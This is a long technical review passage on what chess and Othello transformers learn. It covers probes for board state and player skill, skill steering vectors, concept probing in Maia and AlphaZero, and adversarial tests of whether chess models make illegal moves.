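Karvonen's chess models received only the text of the moves, so any information about the players' strength had to come from the moves themselves. Lichess records a rating for every player, which let Karvonen train linear probes to recover it from the models' activations. He first tried to predict White's exact rating from activations between turns 25 and 35, since the opening reveals little about skill. The average error was 150 points, compared with 215 for an untrained network. Most of the games had ratings between 1550 and 1900, so a guess near the middle of that range would usually be close.

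He then gave the probe an easier task, which was to tell players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050.

| Network | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| 8 layers | 70.2% | 88.6% |
| 16 layers | 69.3% | 90.5% |

In the larger network, training removed 69% of the untrained network's error for skill, compared with 98% for the board. Skill was easiest to read at the last layer, while the board was easiest to read at layer 6 of the 8-layer network and layer 12 of the 16-layer network. Karvonen suggests that the network computes the board and a range of possible moves in parallel with an estimate of skill, which then influences the choice of move in the final layers. He can't explain why the probes on untrained networks also became more accurate with depth.

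The probe may be predicting skill partly from the position. By turn 25, a weak player is more likely to have lost a piece for nothing, and a network that only tracked the board would also represent that loss. The comparison with an untrained network doesn't rule this out. A baseline that predicts skill from the true board alone, like the one Garg proposed for Othello, would show how much the activations add.

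### Adding and subtracting skill

Changing the activations is a better test. Karvonen averaged the activations from 2,000 games by strong players, again between turns 25 and 35, did the same for 2,000 games by weak players, and subtracted the second average from the first. The difference is a skill vector of 512 numbers. He added a small multiple of this vector to a constant term in several layers to make the model play better, or subtracted it to make the model play worse. Either change affected every character of the game. A second vector, made from the weights of the skill probe, worked less well. Too large a multiple made the model produce illegal moves and random characters, so he used only multiples that kept at least 98% of moves legal.

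The models then played 5,000 games in each condition against Stockfish at its lowest level, which Karvonen puts at about 1300 Elo. Some games began from the normal starting position and others after 20 random moves. The table gives the score, counting a draw as half a win.

| Model and start | Unchanged | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
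| 8 layers, normal | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers, 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

Adding skill helps only a little when games begin from the normal starting position. Karvonen points out that the average rating in the training games was 1690, above the model's own level, so the model was probably already predicting moves about as good as it could produce. Adding skill helps much more after random moves. The larger model's score then rises 2.6-fold, recovering 26.5 of the 52.9 points it lost because of the random start.

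His explanation is that the model treats the random moves as evidence of weak players and predicts the bad moves such players would make next. The skill probe put 99.4% of 4,000 games with random starts in the low-skill group, but this alone is weak evidence because the probe had to choose between two groups of human players and had never been exposed to random play. The improvement in the score is more convincing, because a disturbance unrelated to skill is unlikely to double or triple the points the model wins. Such a disturbance might well ruin the model's play, so the "subtracted" column is less informative.

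Random moves are therefore a sign of low skill to a model trained on human games, but not to one trained on random games. This complicates any test that uses random positions to measure what a human-game model has learned, since the model may play worse because its estimate of the players' skill has dropped, even if it still represents the board correctly. A lower skill estimate less plausibly explains illegal moves, because weak players' games also contain only legal moves, so the Othello model's failures after forced random moves need another explanation.

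### The same concepts at every rating

Later chess networks take the players' ratings as an input, so researchers can change the skill level and keep everything else the same. Tang and colleagues' Maia-2 receives the position and both ratings and predicts the move a person would play. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) collected over a million positions in which Maia-2 predicts a serious mistake at the lowest rating and the best move at higher ones. They then trained linear probes for 172 concepts, such as whether a particular piece is under threat.

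The probes were right about 96% of the time, and their accuracy varied by only about half a percentage point between ratings. So at the lower ratings, the network still represented threats even when its predicted moves ignored them. To test whether this information could support a better move, Jiao and colleagues retrained only the last linear layer, which turns activations into move scores. They trained a separate version of this layer for each of 71 concepts.

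| Intervention | Best move chosen, ratings below 1200 |
|---|---|
| None | 14.4% |
| Amplifying random features | 16.3% |
| Amplifying features linked to the concept | 42.7% |
| Last layer retrained on activations from all ratings | 82.8% |
| Last layer retrained on activations from the highest rating only | 80.0% |

The features in the middle rows come from a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into many parts, only a few of which are active at once. The last row is the most informative, because that layer was trained without the low-rating activations and still found the best move in most of them. On positions about other concepts, the new layers did worse than the original one at all but the lowest ratings, so retraining didn't simply produce a better player.

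This is a clear case of a probe reading information that has little influence on the output. It also fits Karvonen's result that, after a random start, his model could play better than it did. Jiao and colleagues caution that their retrained layer shows what the activations can support but doesn't identify the mechanism that makes Maia-2 play worse at low ratings.

Tang and colleagues had earlier found that probes for an overall evaluation of the position varied with the rating in Maia-2, while probes for concepts unrelated to skill did not. The two results are compatible because judging who stands better is part of what separates strong players from weak ones, while whether a knight is under threat is a fact about the board. The 172 concepts include no long-term judgements or plans of several moves.

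Skill level also affects which layers the computation happens in. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, studied Maia-3, a successor with eight layers of 16 attention heads. He removed one head at a time, recorded how much the score of a move changed, and computed the average layer weighted by these changes. As the rating rose from 700 to 2500, this average moved 0.88 layers deeper for knight forks, in which a knight attacks the king and queen at once, and about half a layer deeper for forks by other pieces. The average also moved deeper for blunders, which the network considers less likely as the rating rises, so growing confidence in a move isn't the cause.

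The two Maia networks provide little evidence about whether models can learn the rules from human games, because both receive the position directly. Maia-2's training targets also included lists of legal moves.

### Concepts learned from self-play

If purposeful play teaches additional features, the players shouldn't have to be human. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. Its network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an expected result. A search through possible continuations improves on these predictions, and the network then trains on the moves the search preferred and on the results of the games. A network with random weights plays the first of these generated games, and the play gets stronger as training goes on.

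McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, probed each of its 20 layers at many points during a million training steps. Some of their concepts were parts of Stockfish's formula for evaluating a position, such as king safety and the mobility of the pieces. They wrote another 116 themselves, including forks and pins. They tested the probes on positions from human games, which AlphaZero had never seen. For concepts with a numerical value they measured accuracy by

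r² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the average)

which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. For Stockfish's total score, r² exceeded 0.75 from layer 10 onwards after 64,000 steps, although it had been very low early in training. A second training run gave much the same picture. Because the network receives the board as input, the researchers also trained probes directly on that input. Many concepts were easier to predict from the activations, so the network had done some of the work of computing them.

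*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) also found strategic concepts in an AlphaZero network that plays Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of the board. Concepts about the end of the game were clearest in the last layers, and concepts about long-term planning in the middle layers.

A network trained without human games can therefore develop concepts that people use. This suggests that such features come from purposeful play rather than from human play in particular, though neither study includes a network trained on random play for comparison. AlphaZero's earliest games were close to random, but the network had received very little training by then, so its development over time can't separate the effect of more purposeful games from the effect of more training.

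Self-play games and human games contain somewhat different patterns. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023, published in PNAS in 2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues fed 17,184 positions from each source to the same AlphaZero network. They then computed the rank of the activations, which is the number of independent directions needed to describe them, as a rough proxy for how many concepts they contain.

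| Where measured | Human games | AlphaZero's games |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 |
| Layer 19 | 7,857 | 8,269 |
| Layer 23, where move selection begins | 6,544 | 6,771 |

The human positions vary slightly more at the input, but AlphaZero's own positions use 5% more directions at layer 19. This is suggestive at best, because AlphaZero's own positions resemble those it trained on, and it may make finer distinctions among them. A network trained on human games might show the reverse.

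Schut and colleagues also searched for individual concepts by comparing the line AlphaZero chose with worse lines it had considered. Writing z for the activation vector, they looked for the sparsest vector v such that v · z is higher at each step of the chosen line than at the same step of the worse one. They kept only concepts that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples, which eliminated 97.6%. They then dropped 27.1% of the rest because AlphaZero's games didn't explain them better than human games did.

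Four grandmasters attempted puzzles based on the remaining concepts before and after studying AlphaZero's solutions to some of the puzzles. All four improved, by 6 to 42 percentage points. However, each attempted only 12 to 16 puzzles per stage, so the smallest improvement amounts to one extra puzzle solved, and the puzzles before and after were different. The experiment makes it plausible that AlphaZero's games contain ideas that strong players rarely use, but it can't show how many.

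*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) makes a cleaner comparison of human games and self-play possible, because it used one design for both Maia-3, which learned from human games on Lichess, and a new version of Leela, which learned from self-play. Running the same probes on both networks would show which concepts depend on the source of the games, although the training targets also differ. Maia-3 predicts the move a person played, while Leela predicts how a search distributed its effort among the moves. McGrath, Schut and Jiao and their colleagues each probed a single kind of network, so their results don't provide this comparison.

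### Why concepts fade in deeper layers

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues examined a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays at grandmaster level without search. Monroe and colleagues describe networks of this type as distilled from strong oracles, meaning they learn to reproduce a much stronger player's judgements. The transformer's training was therefore purposeful, but it didn't consist of imitating people's moves.

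Lomasov and colleagues probed four of the network's 18 layers for six strategic themes, such as control of the centre. The probes' accuracy reached about 85% in the early layers and fell to between 50% and 65% by layer 15. They conclude that the network starts with representations resembling human concepts and moves towards "alien" ones that win games.

There are less dramatic explanations for this decline. McGrath and colleagues found a similar one in AlphaZero for threats and material balance, and suggest that the network uses this information and then discards it, or stores it in a form that a linear probe can't read. The board also becomes harder to read in the last layers of Othello-GPT. In addition, the themes are closely tied to particular moves. For example, "advancement of a/b/c pawns" practically describes a move. Lomasov and colleagues added the network's chosen move to the input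 when they recorded the activations, so a probe near the input may be detecting that move rather than a strategic idea.

They also built a test from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row at the start, so that memorised openings are of no use. It has 240 positions, 40 for each theme. Probes trained on ordinary chess did worse on it:

| Theme (sparse linear probe) | Ordinary chess | Chess960 |
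|---|---|---|
| Advancement of a/b/c pawns | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Advancement of f/g/h pawns | 84.6% | 75.8% |
| Control of the centre | 77.2% | 72.9% |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% |
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% |

Lomasov and colleagues report a drop of 10 to 20%, but their table shows drops of 1 to 12 percentage points across the three probing methods. They interpret this as a sign that the network relies on memorised patterns. The probes themselves could have caused the drop, since they were trained only on ordinary positions. Probes trained and tested on Chess960 did no better overall, but they were trained on very few positions.

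### Whether there is room for both

These results make it likely that purposeful games teach a network things that random games don't, but they don't show that the network learns to track the board less well as a result. AlphaZero, the Maia networks and the 270-million-parameter transformer receive the position as input, so they don't have to reconstruct it from a list of moves. Only Karvonen's models both reconstruct the board and learn additional features, and they do both well.

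His smaller model has as many layers and dimensions as Othello-GPT. It has to distinguish 12 kinds of piece, where Othello-GPT distinguishes two colours of disc, yet probes can read both the board and the players' skill from it. A shortage of dimensions is therefore unlikely to explain why the human-game Othello model represents the board inaccurately. A shortage of layers is more plausible, because that model may need the same later layers to compute which discs flip and which moves people prefer.

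Li, Nanda and Vafa and their colleagues did not probe the human-game Othello model for skill or strategy, so even the claim that it has such features is an inference from its training data. One could test whether estimating skill competes with representing the board by training two Othello networks on the same human games and giving one of them the players' ratings. If that network represented the board better, estimating skill had been taking up capacity in the other. Karvonen's larger model, with twice as many layers, represented both the board and skill slightly better than the smaller one. Competition for layers would produce this pattern, but so would a larger network being better at everything.

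## Chess experiments that vary the data and the training target

In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity compare training on random and human chess games, and probe the networks for the board. They trained 24 networks of the same design, one for each combination of six sets of games and four training targets. Yuan and Søgaard also compared random and human games, in equal numbers, but didn't probe for the board, while Karvonen's study included probing but no training on random play.

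Each network is a transformer with 12 layers, 768 dimensions and 86 million parameters, more than three times as many parameters as Othello-GPT. It reads each move as a starting square and a destination square, with an extra token when a pawn promotes. Another token marks the end of the game. Three of the six datasets contain random legal games. The others are Millionbase, a collection of high-quality human games, and the Lichess and Stockfish games from Karvonen's work. Balogh and Jelasity removed games longer than 150 moves, counting White's and Black's moves separately. Every network went through its dataset three times, so networks with more games also had more training steps.

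The first training target is the usual next-token prediction, and the second is the complete set of legal moves in each position. The other two add a linear board probe to one of these targets and train it together with the network, which trains the network to represent the board in a form the probe can decode.

### Random and human games in equal numbers

The table gives results for the six networks trained only to predict the next token. "Pieces correct" excludes empty squares that the probe also classifies as empty.

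| Training games | Moves in the set | Legal moves predicted | Squares correct | Pieces correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 500,000 | 48 million | 96.34% | 84.2% | 60.1% |
| Random, 2 million | 194 million | 99.14% | 91.8% | 78.6% |
| Random, 10 million | 969 million | 99.86% | 95.5% | 88.1% |
| Human (Millionbase), 500,000 | 37 million | 96.40% | 90.1% | 74.7% |
| Stockfish, 8 million | 642 million | 99.77% | 96.4% | 88.6% |
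| Human (Lichess), 16 million | 1,138 million | 99.85% | 97.0% | 91.8% |

When the network is trained on random games, the probe's error falls from about ten squares per position to about three as the number of games grows from 500,000 to 10 million. With 500,000 games of each kind, the probe reads the board more accurately from the network trained on human games, even though those games contain fewer moves in total. The gap between the two Othello models runs the other way, as one might expect if it came mostly from the number of games. The chess result fits poorly with the view that human games hide the rules, which predicts that human games would produce a worse board when the numbers of games are equal.

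However, the two networks had different tests. Balogh and Jelasity trained each probe on 50,000 games from its network's own training set and tested it on unseen games, apparently of the same kind. Human games are shorter, and these probes get worse at finding pieces as a game goes on. People also tend to leave pieces on familiar squares, such as a castled king on g1, so a probe can guess more of a human board even if the network hasn't tracked it. Garg's floors for Othello were meant to measure this kind of guessing, but these chess games have no such floors.

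Empty squares inflate all the accuracies. Late in a game most squares are empty, and a probe can classify nearly all of these correctly while misclassifying many of the pieces. Balogh and Jelasity gave the squares with pieces between 2 and 20 times as much weight in training, but this improved piece accuracy only slightly. But emptier boards probably don't explain the difference in accuracy between random and human games at 500,000 games. A probe can only be wrong on squares that hold a piece or that it predicts hold one, so dividing the error on all squares by the error on those squares gives roughly their share of the board. That share is 40% for the random games (15.8/40.0) and 39% for the human ones (9.9/25.3).

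Both sets of games seem to contain enough information to track the board. With 500,000 games, the networks trained together with a probe reached 98.3% accuracy on random games and 98.8% on human games, shrinking the difference from six points to half a point. Their legal-move rates hardly changed. The lower accuracies in the table may therefore reflect what next-token training leaves readable in the last layer, where these probes were placed, more than how hard the boards are to compute.

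### Soundness and how to disprove it

A model can have a high legal-move rate on ordinary games and still have gaps in what it has learned, so Balogh and Jelasity test for soundness instead. A model is sound if it picks a legal move after every legal sequence of moves that leaves the game unfinished. Testing can show that a model is unsound by finding a single illegal move, but it can't prove that a model is sound.

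A sound model produces only legal moves, but it need not consider every legal move possible. Theoretical results cited in the paper show that no learner can be guaranteed to recover exactly the permitted sequences from examples alone, even for fairly simple languages. Under reasonable assumptions, however, it is possible to learn to produce only permitted ones. Soundness is therefore a fairer standard for models of human play than the sequence tests by Vafa and colleagues, which can penalise a model for giving a very low probability to a legal move that nobody plays.

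To look for failures, an attacking program plays White against the model, which plays Black and always picks its most probable continuation. The attacker may only make legal moves. If s is the game so far and w a legal move for White, the strongest attack gives w the score

f(w) = max M(r | s, w), taken over all illegal replies r

where M is the model's probability for the reply. The attacker plays the move with the highest score. For example, if the most probable illegal reply has a probability of 0.02 after one move, 0.15 after a second and 0.04 after a third, White plays the second. The attack succeeds as soon as an illegal reply becomes the model's first choice. It looks only one reply ahead, so a failed attempt is no proof that the position was safe.

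For comparison, Balogh and Jelasity also had White play random legal moves, the moves the model rated most likely, or those it rated least likely. Each attacker played 1,000 games against each model, and every game started with ten moves from that model's training set.

The attack that seeks illegal replies succeeded in 97.2% of games against the model trained on 10 million random games and in about 38% against the model trained on 16 million Lichess games, so neither model is sound. The openings came from each model's own training games, which means the two tests did not start from equally unfamiliar positions. Much of the Lichess model's apparent reliability came from starting in familiar positions. When its games began with random moves instead, the attack's success rate rose to 66.7% after 20 random moves, 78.5% after 40 and 86.4% after 60.

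The size of the difference also depends on the network's design. Balogh and Jelasity trained another 24 networks of about the same size using the LLaMA design, which represents the order of tokens differently. The same attack succeeded in 97.9% of games against the random-play version and 65.9% against the Lichess version. The attack again succeeded more often against the random-play version, but the Lichess figure is much higher than the 38% for the first design.

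### Wrong endings and long games

An attack also counts as successful if the model predicts that the game has ended when it hasn't. Against the model trained on 10 million random games, the attack forced an illegal move in 44.5% of games and a wrong ending in 50.2%. Wrong endings thus make up over half of the 97.2%. (The two figures add up to only 94.7%, and the paper does not explain the rest.)

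Looking only at the total hides how much the models gain from more random games:

| Random games in training | Illegal move forced | Wrong ending forced | Average moves in the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 84.2% | 15.3% | 20.9 |
| 2 million | 69.5% | 30.3% | 27.9 |
| 10 million | 44.5% | 50.2% | 51.5 |

The attack succeeds almost every time in all three cases, but with more training games it takes longer and produces fewer illegal moves. A model that avoids illegal moves for longer also has more chances to predict a wrong ending.

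Random-play models may be especially prone to predicting the end of a game too early because they spread their probability over many moves. If no starting square has a probability above 15%, a 16% estimate that the game is over makes the end of the game the model's top prediction. A model of human play often gives one good move a much higher probability, so the same estimate would not change its top prediction. This explanation is likely but untested.

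When White played the Lichess model's own preferred moves, 28.7% of games contained an error, with wrong endings in 21.2% and illegal moves in 3.0%. Some of the wrong endings may be good predictions of what a person would do after a serious mistake, even though they break the rules of this test. About 70% of the model's training games end early, mostly because a player resigns or both agree to a draw.

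Differences in game length also distort the comparison. A model trained on purposeful games can checkmate a random opponent quickly, while a model trained on random play may play much longer games and so have many more chances to make an illegal move. The last column of the next table therefore gives the number of illegal moves per 100 moves by the model when White plays at random. This rate is the share of games with an illegal move divided by half the average number of moves, since the model makes every second move.

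| Training games | Games with any error | With an illegal move | With a wrong ending | Average moves | Illegal per 100 model moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 500,000 | 95.4% | 60.9% | 25.1% | 79.0 | 1.5 |
| Random, 2 million | 85.4% | 29.8% | 35.6% | 92.9 | 0.64 |
| Random, 10 million | 67.3% | 9.3% | 16.4% | 106.5 | 0.17 |
| Human, 500,000 | 82.3% | 72.4% | 3.5% | 65.4 | 2.2 |
| Stockfish, 8 million | 14.9% | 12.1% | 1.1% | 51.8 | 0.47 |
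| Human, 16 million | 10.7% | 4.9% | 2.4% | 50.4 | 0.19 |

The Lichess model looks more than six times as reliable as the largest random-play model when measured by the share of games with an error, but the two make illegal moves at about the same rate. At 500,000 games, the random-play model makes fewer illegal moves than the human-game model, although the board is harder to read from its activations. This fits the view that models learn the rules more thoroughly from random games, at least for play against a random opponent.

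The rates are uncertain because the two kinds of error often don't add up to the total. For the model trained on 10 million random games, they leave 41.6 points unexplained. The missing errors most likely come from games that ran past 150 moves, the length of the longest training games, since Balogh and Jelasity found that many models suddenly become extremely unreliable beyond this limit. If they were ordinary illegal moves instead, the rate would be about 1.0 per 100 for this model and 0.3 for the Lichess model, so the Lichess model would have the lower rate after all.

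Balogh and Jelasity take the collapse after 150 moves as a sign that the models don't represent the board in an abstract form that is independent of game length. A simpler explanation may be that the models learn a separate vector for each position in the token sequence, and training never adjusted the vectors for positions beyond the longest games. Even a correct board computation could break down when it uses these untrained vectors. Some of the LLaMA networks, which don't use such vectors, could still predict legal moves after 150 moves, though they made more errors before that point.

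### Engine games as a test of human origin

The Stockfish model should resemble the random-play models, whose games also came from a program, if human origin matters, but the Lichess model if purposeful play matters. The 8 million Stockfish games and 10 million random games are close enough in number for the comparison to be useful.

Probe accuracy doesn't settle the question, because the scores are fairly close and the test games differ. Accuracy on pieces is 88.6% for the Stockfish model, 88.1% for the largest random-play model and 91.8% for the Lichess model. The models differ more clearly in their behaviour. In the table below, the attack on summed probabilities is a variant that adds up the probabilities of all illegal replies instead of taking only the highest.

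| Measure | Random, 10 million | Stockfish, 8 million | Lichess, 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error against random White | 67.3% | 14.9% | 10.7% |
| Success of attack on summed probabilities | 99.4% | 64.4% | 48.1% |
| Success of original attack when the model samples from its top four tokens | 95.8% | 78.7% | 65.4% |
| End of the game recognised | 68.1% | 25.1% | 31.2% |
| Perplexity per token | 5.76 | 2.38 | 2.16 |

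Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options that a model's prediction is spread across. By this measure, Stockfish games are almost as predictable as human games, while random games are much less predictable.

Balogh and Jelasity tested whether the models could predict the end of a game, using 10,000 games that end in checkmate and 1,000 that end in stalemate. A model succeeded on a game only if it predicted the end after the last move and nowhere earlier. The Stockfish model did worse than the Lichess model, although all the Stockfish games end according to the rules, as the random games do. The many resignations in the Lichess data therefore may not explain that model's poor result.

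The models also differ in the errors they make. The large next-token models trained on human or Stockfish games make most of their errors on pawn moves, while models trained on random play make most of theirs on king moves. On nearly every behavioural measure, the Stockfish model is closer to the model trained on human games than to the random-play models. Whether the moves had a purpose seems to matter much more than whether people or a program produced the games.

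The Stockfish model still makes illegal moves more than twice as often as the Lichess model when playing against an opponent that moves at random. It was trained on half as many games, and White was always a very strong engine in those games, so a White player making random moves is especially unfamiliar to it. The experiment can't separate the effects of these two differences. It also provides little evidence about human skill itself, since the Stockfish set includes opponents of many strengths.

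### Training on every legal move

If models learn the rules poorly from human games because people avoid many legal moves, one remedy is to keep the games and change the training target. At each point in a game, a program lists the legal continuations, and the network learns to match a probability distribution over them. The target gives equal probability to every starting square with a movable piece and then, once the starting square is known, to each of that piece's legal destinations.

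After 1. e4 e5, for example, White has 12 movable pieces and 29 legal moves. Each piece's starting square gets a probability of 1/12, split equally among that piece's legal moves. The king can move only to e2, so that move gets the full 1/12, while the bishop on f1 has five possible destinations, so each bishop move gets 1/60. Every legal move has some probability under this target, though not always the same amount, and every illegal move has none.

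For random games, training the model to predict every legal move mainly removes chance from the training data. Next-token training would lead the model to the same set of moves over many games, but it provides only one example per position. The change is much larger for human and Stockfish games. The positions still come from purposeful play, but training no longer rewards the model for predicting which moves the players prefer.

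| Training games | Illegal moves, next-token target | Illegal moves, all-legal-moves target | Squares correct, next-token | Squares correct, all legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 500,000 | 3.66% | 4.61% | 84.2% | 82.4% |
| Random, 2 million | 0.86% | 1.38% | 91.8% | 87.5% |
| Random, 10 million | 0.14% | 0.15% | 95.5% | 94.1% |
| Human, 500,000 | 3.60% | 3.29% | 90.1% | 88.5% |
| Stockfish, 8 million | 0.23% | 0.09% | 96.4% | 95.8% |
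| Human, 16 million | 0.15% | 0.02% | 97.0% | 97.3% |

On ordinary test games, the new target reduces illegal moves for all three purposeful datasets but for none of the random ones. The Lichess model's error rate falls to less than a seventh of its former value. This is good evidence that some of the rules are hard to learn from expert moves, especially since the new target makes the test harder. When a model spreads its probability evenly, no move is much more likely than the others, so a small error can rank an illegal move first.

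However, the probes' accuracy falls slightly for five of the six datasets and rises by only 0.3 points for Lichess. If learning every legal move requires a better representation of the board, these probes don't detect the improvement. The models may have lacked information about how to apply the rules rather than about the board, or the representation may have improved only in earlier layers.

Another result fits the idea that models of human play learn less about unpopular moves. When the next-token models sample from their four most probable tokens instead of always taking the first, the share of games with an error against a random opponent rises from 10.7% to 24.6% for the Lichess model and from 14.9% to 32.6% for the Stockfish model. For the model trained on 10 million random games, the share barely changes, from 67.3% to 70.3%. The Lichess and Stockfish models' lower-ranked choices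 are evidently less reliable than their first choice, though the random-play model had less room for an increase because so many of its games already contained an error.

Many of the errors that the Lichess model makes under attack after training on the new target probably come from longer games, so they don't necessarily contradict the target's benefit. Against a random opponent, the share of games with an error rises from 10.7% to 91.4%, but the average game also grows from 50.4 to 131.7 moves. A model trained to spread its probability over all legal moves isn't trained to win, and it rarely checkmates its opponent. Only 15.1% of the games contain an illegal move counted in the paper's breakdown, and 1.6% have a wrong ending. Most of the other games with errors probably fail after the 150-move limit.

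Balogh and Jelasity interpret the longer games as a sign of greater resilience. This is reasonable for the random-play models, since the strongest attack succeeds almost every time with either training target. For models trained on 10 million random games, the attack takes 81.4 moves on average with the new target and 51.5 with the old one, but for those trained on 500,000 games there is no improvement. For the Lichess model against a random opponent, the comparison is misleading, because most of the shorter games ended without any error by the model.

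The new target also makes it possible to compare the positions themselves, because all the networks now learn to predict the same thing. These are the numbers of illegal moves per 100 model moves against a random opponent, calculated as before:

| Training games | Next-token target | All-legal-moves target |
|---|---|---|
| Random, 500,000 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Human, 500,000 | 2.2 | 4.0 |
| Random, 10 million | 0.17 | 0.09 |
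| Stockfish, 8 million | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| Human, 16 million | 0.19 | 0.23 |

When the training target is the full list of legal moves, the models trained on random positions make less than half as many illegal moves as those trained on human positions, both at 500,000 games and with the largest sets. The range of positions in training is a better explanation than the players' choice of moves, which can't explain the difference because the target no longer depends on it. Random games prepare a network for the strange positions that a random opponent creates, while the Lichess model has the lowest error rate of all on ordinary games like those it was trained on.

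This comparison has the same uncertainty about unexplained errors, and the models' own style of play also affects it. With the old target, the Lichess model's good moves keep returning the game to familiar positions, but with the new one, both sides play aimlessly and the position becomes less familiar with every move. This may be why the Lichess model doesn't improve. A cleaner test would give all the networks the same fixed positions, half from human games and half from random games.

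### Whether the models use the board that the probes read

Balogh and Jelasity conclude from several kinds of evidence that the board read by their probes plays no causal role in most of the models' predictions.

In one experiment, White attacks the probe by choosing the legal move that makes the probe's reading of the board least accurate. If the model relied on the board the probe reads, it should then make many illegal moves. The attack reduces the probe's accuracy, but it causes the largest random-play model to make an illegal move in only 54.1% of games, compared with 67.3% for random moves. Against the Lichess model after 60 random opening moves, the attack succeeds in 24.5% of games, about half the rate for random moves.

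Even when this attack works, a mistaken board is rarely the obvious cause. For the three next-token models with the largest training sets, only 14% to 19% of the illegal moves would have been legal on the board read by the probe. (The paper's text reverses this measure, but only the definition in the table's caption fits the paper's argument.) The remaining moves were illegal on the probe's board too. The model may not have used that board, or may have used it but applied the rules wrongly.

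The types of error leave the same ambiguity because the most common ones, including choosing a piece that can't move and jumping over another piece, fit either explanation. Moving from an empty square or moving an opponent's piece points clearly to an incorrect board state, but these errors are less common.

Gradients provide further evidence. For the last layer's activation vector x, ∂L_board/∂x is the direction in which the probe's loss rises fastest, and ∂L_move/∂x is the corresponding direction for the move prediction. In all 24 models these directions are almost at right angles, with an average cosine similarity between 0 and about 0.03, so a small change to x that improves the probe's board has almost no effect on the loss for the next move.

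This result is less informative than it looks, because the probes read activations after the last layer, where only a linear step remains to turn them into token scores. If the network used a board representation in its middle layers to work out its moves, it would have done so by then, and any remaining trace of the board would have little effect on the output. The interventions by Hazineh and colleagues in Othello and by Karvonen in chess likewise worked in the middle layers but hardly at all in the last one.

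The labels raise a second problem. These probes classify pieces as white or black, whereas Karvonen's successful edits used separate probes for White's and Black's turns. A linear probe can't recover absolute colour from a purely relative encoding, which only distinguishes the current player's pieces from the opponent's. The 97.0% accuracy for the Lichess model therefore suggests that its last layer holds a good deal of information about absolute colour. But the model might choose its moves using a relative board in earlier layers, and the absolute board might be only a by-product.

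Training the network together with the probe was meant to encourage the network to use the board. With the large datasets, joint training made the board almost perfectly readable but hardly changed the success rate of the strongest attack, which went from 97.2% to 97.6% for the model trained on 10 million random games. Because the joint probe also reads the last layer, the network could make the probe accurate by computing the board too late to affect the moves.

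The results in unfamiliar positions are less negative than Balogh and Jelasity suggest. They describe the effect of joint training as negligible, but their figures for the Lichess model after random openings mostly show an improvement:

| White's play | Opening of random moves | Next-token training | With joint board probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 20 | 24.4% | 22.1% |
| Random moves | 40 | 36.0% | 27.2% |
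| Random moves | 60 | 49.5% | 34.3% |
| Seeking illegal replies | 20 | 66.7% | 65.9% |
| Seeking illegal replies | 40 | 78.5% | 73.5% |
| Seeking illegal replies | 60 | 86.4% | 79.7% |

The jointly trained model fails less often in 13 of 15 comparisons, which cover five kinds of attacker and three opening lengths. With 1,000 games each, chance in the choice of openings can't explain a difference as large as 49.5% against 34.3%. But there is only one network of each kind, so the difference could be specific to these two networks. If repeated training runs showed the same difference, that would suggest that learning to represent the board helps a model follow the rules in unfamiliar positions.

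These experiments show that an accurate board in the last layer doesn't guarantee legal moves, but they don't rule out that the networks use an internal board. Others can test this because the release page, *chess-models*, offers all 48 networks and the 24 probes trained separately from them. One could train probes with relative labels on the middle layers, delete single pieces from the internal board as Karvonen did, and compare the effects in the network trained on 500,000 random games with those in the network trained on 500,000 human games.

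## How the networks compute the board, and for which models this is known

Probes and interventions don't show how a network works out the board from the moves. The copy of Othello-GPT trained on human games may run the same computation as the copy trained on random games but make more mistakes, or it may run a different one, for example by tracking only the discs that affect people's choices. Distinguishing these possibilities requires tracing which attention heads collect which moves and which neurons compute the discs from those moves. A group of heads and neurons that carries out one such step is called a circuit.

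### From moves to discs

The network works out which squares are full mostly in its first layer, because attention heads only have to copy which squares have been played to the current move. Nanda and colleagues calculated from the weights what the first layer's heads write when they copy a move, and compared it with the probe's direction for "empty". The cosine similarity averaged −0.86 over the 60 squares, so the heads write nearly the opposite of "empty". A probe distinguishes empty from full squares with 76.8% accuracy before these heads act and 98.9% afterwards.

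The colour of a piece is harder to compute. Nanda and colleagues found some heads that attend only to the moves of the player about to move and others that attend only to the opponent's. Each head attends to every second move, so the same head collects "my" moves whichever colour is playing, which fits the relative encoding. This is only a rule of thumb, because when a player has to pass, the opponent moves twice in a row, and counting every second move then assigns all the earlier moves to the wrong player. Hazineh and colleagues found the same two kinds of head in their own networks, along with heads that attend to the first or the latest move. The "my" and "your" heads attended to moves from the whole game in early layers but only to the most recent moves in later ones.

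Such heads can supply a record of who placed each disc, which gets about 80% of squares right by Garg's measure. The remaining squares depend on which discs were flipped. Nanda and colleagues trained a linear probe to read which discs the latest move had flipped, and its F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) reached 97%. When they subtracted the "flipped" direction for one disc, the average number of errors, measured against the altered board, fell from 1.69 to 0.49, so the network's predictions depend on this information too.

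### One local rule

An ordinary program would keep a board and update it after each move, up to 60 times in a row, but Othello-GPT has only eight layers. A commenter under *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that if the board for one move is complete only at a certain layer, that same layer can't use it to work out the board for the next move. The network therefore has to work from partial results.

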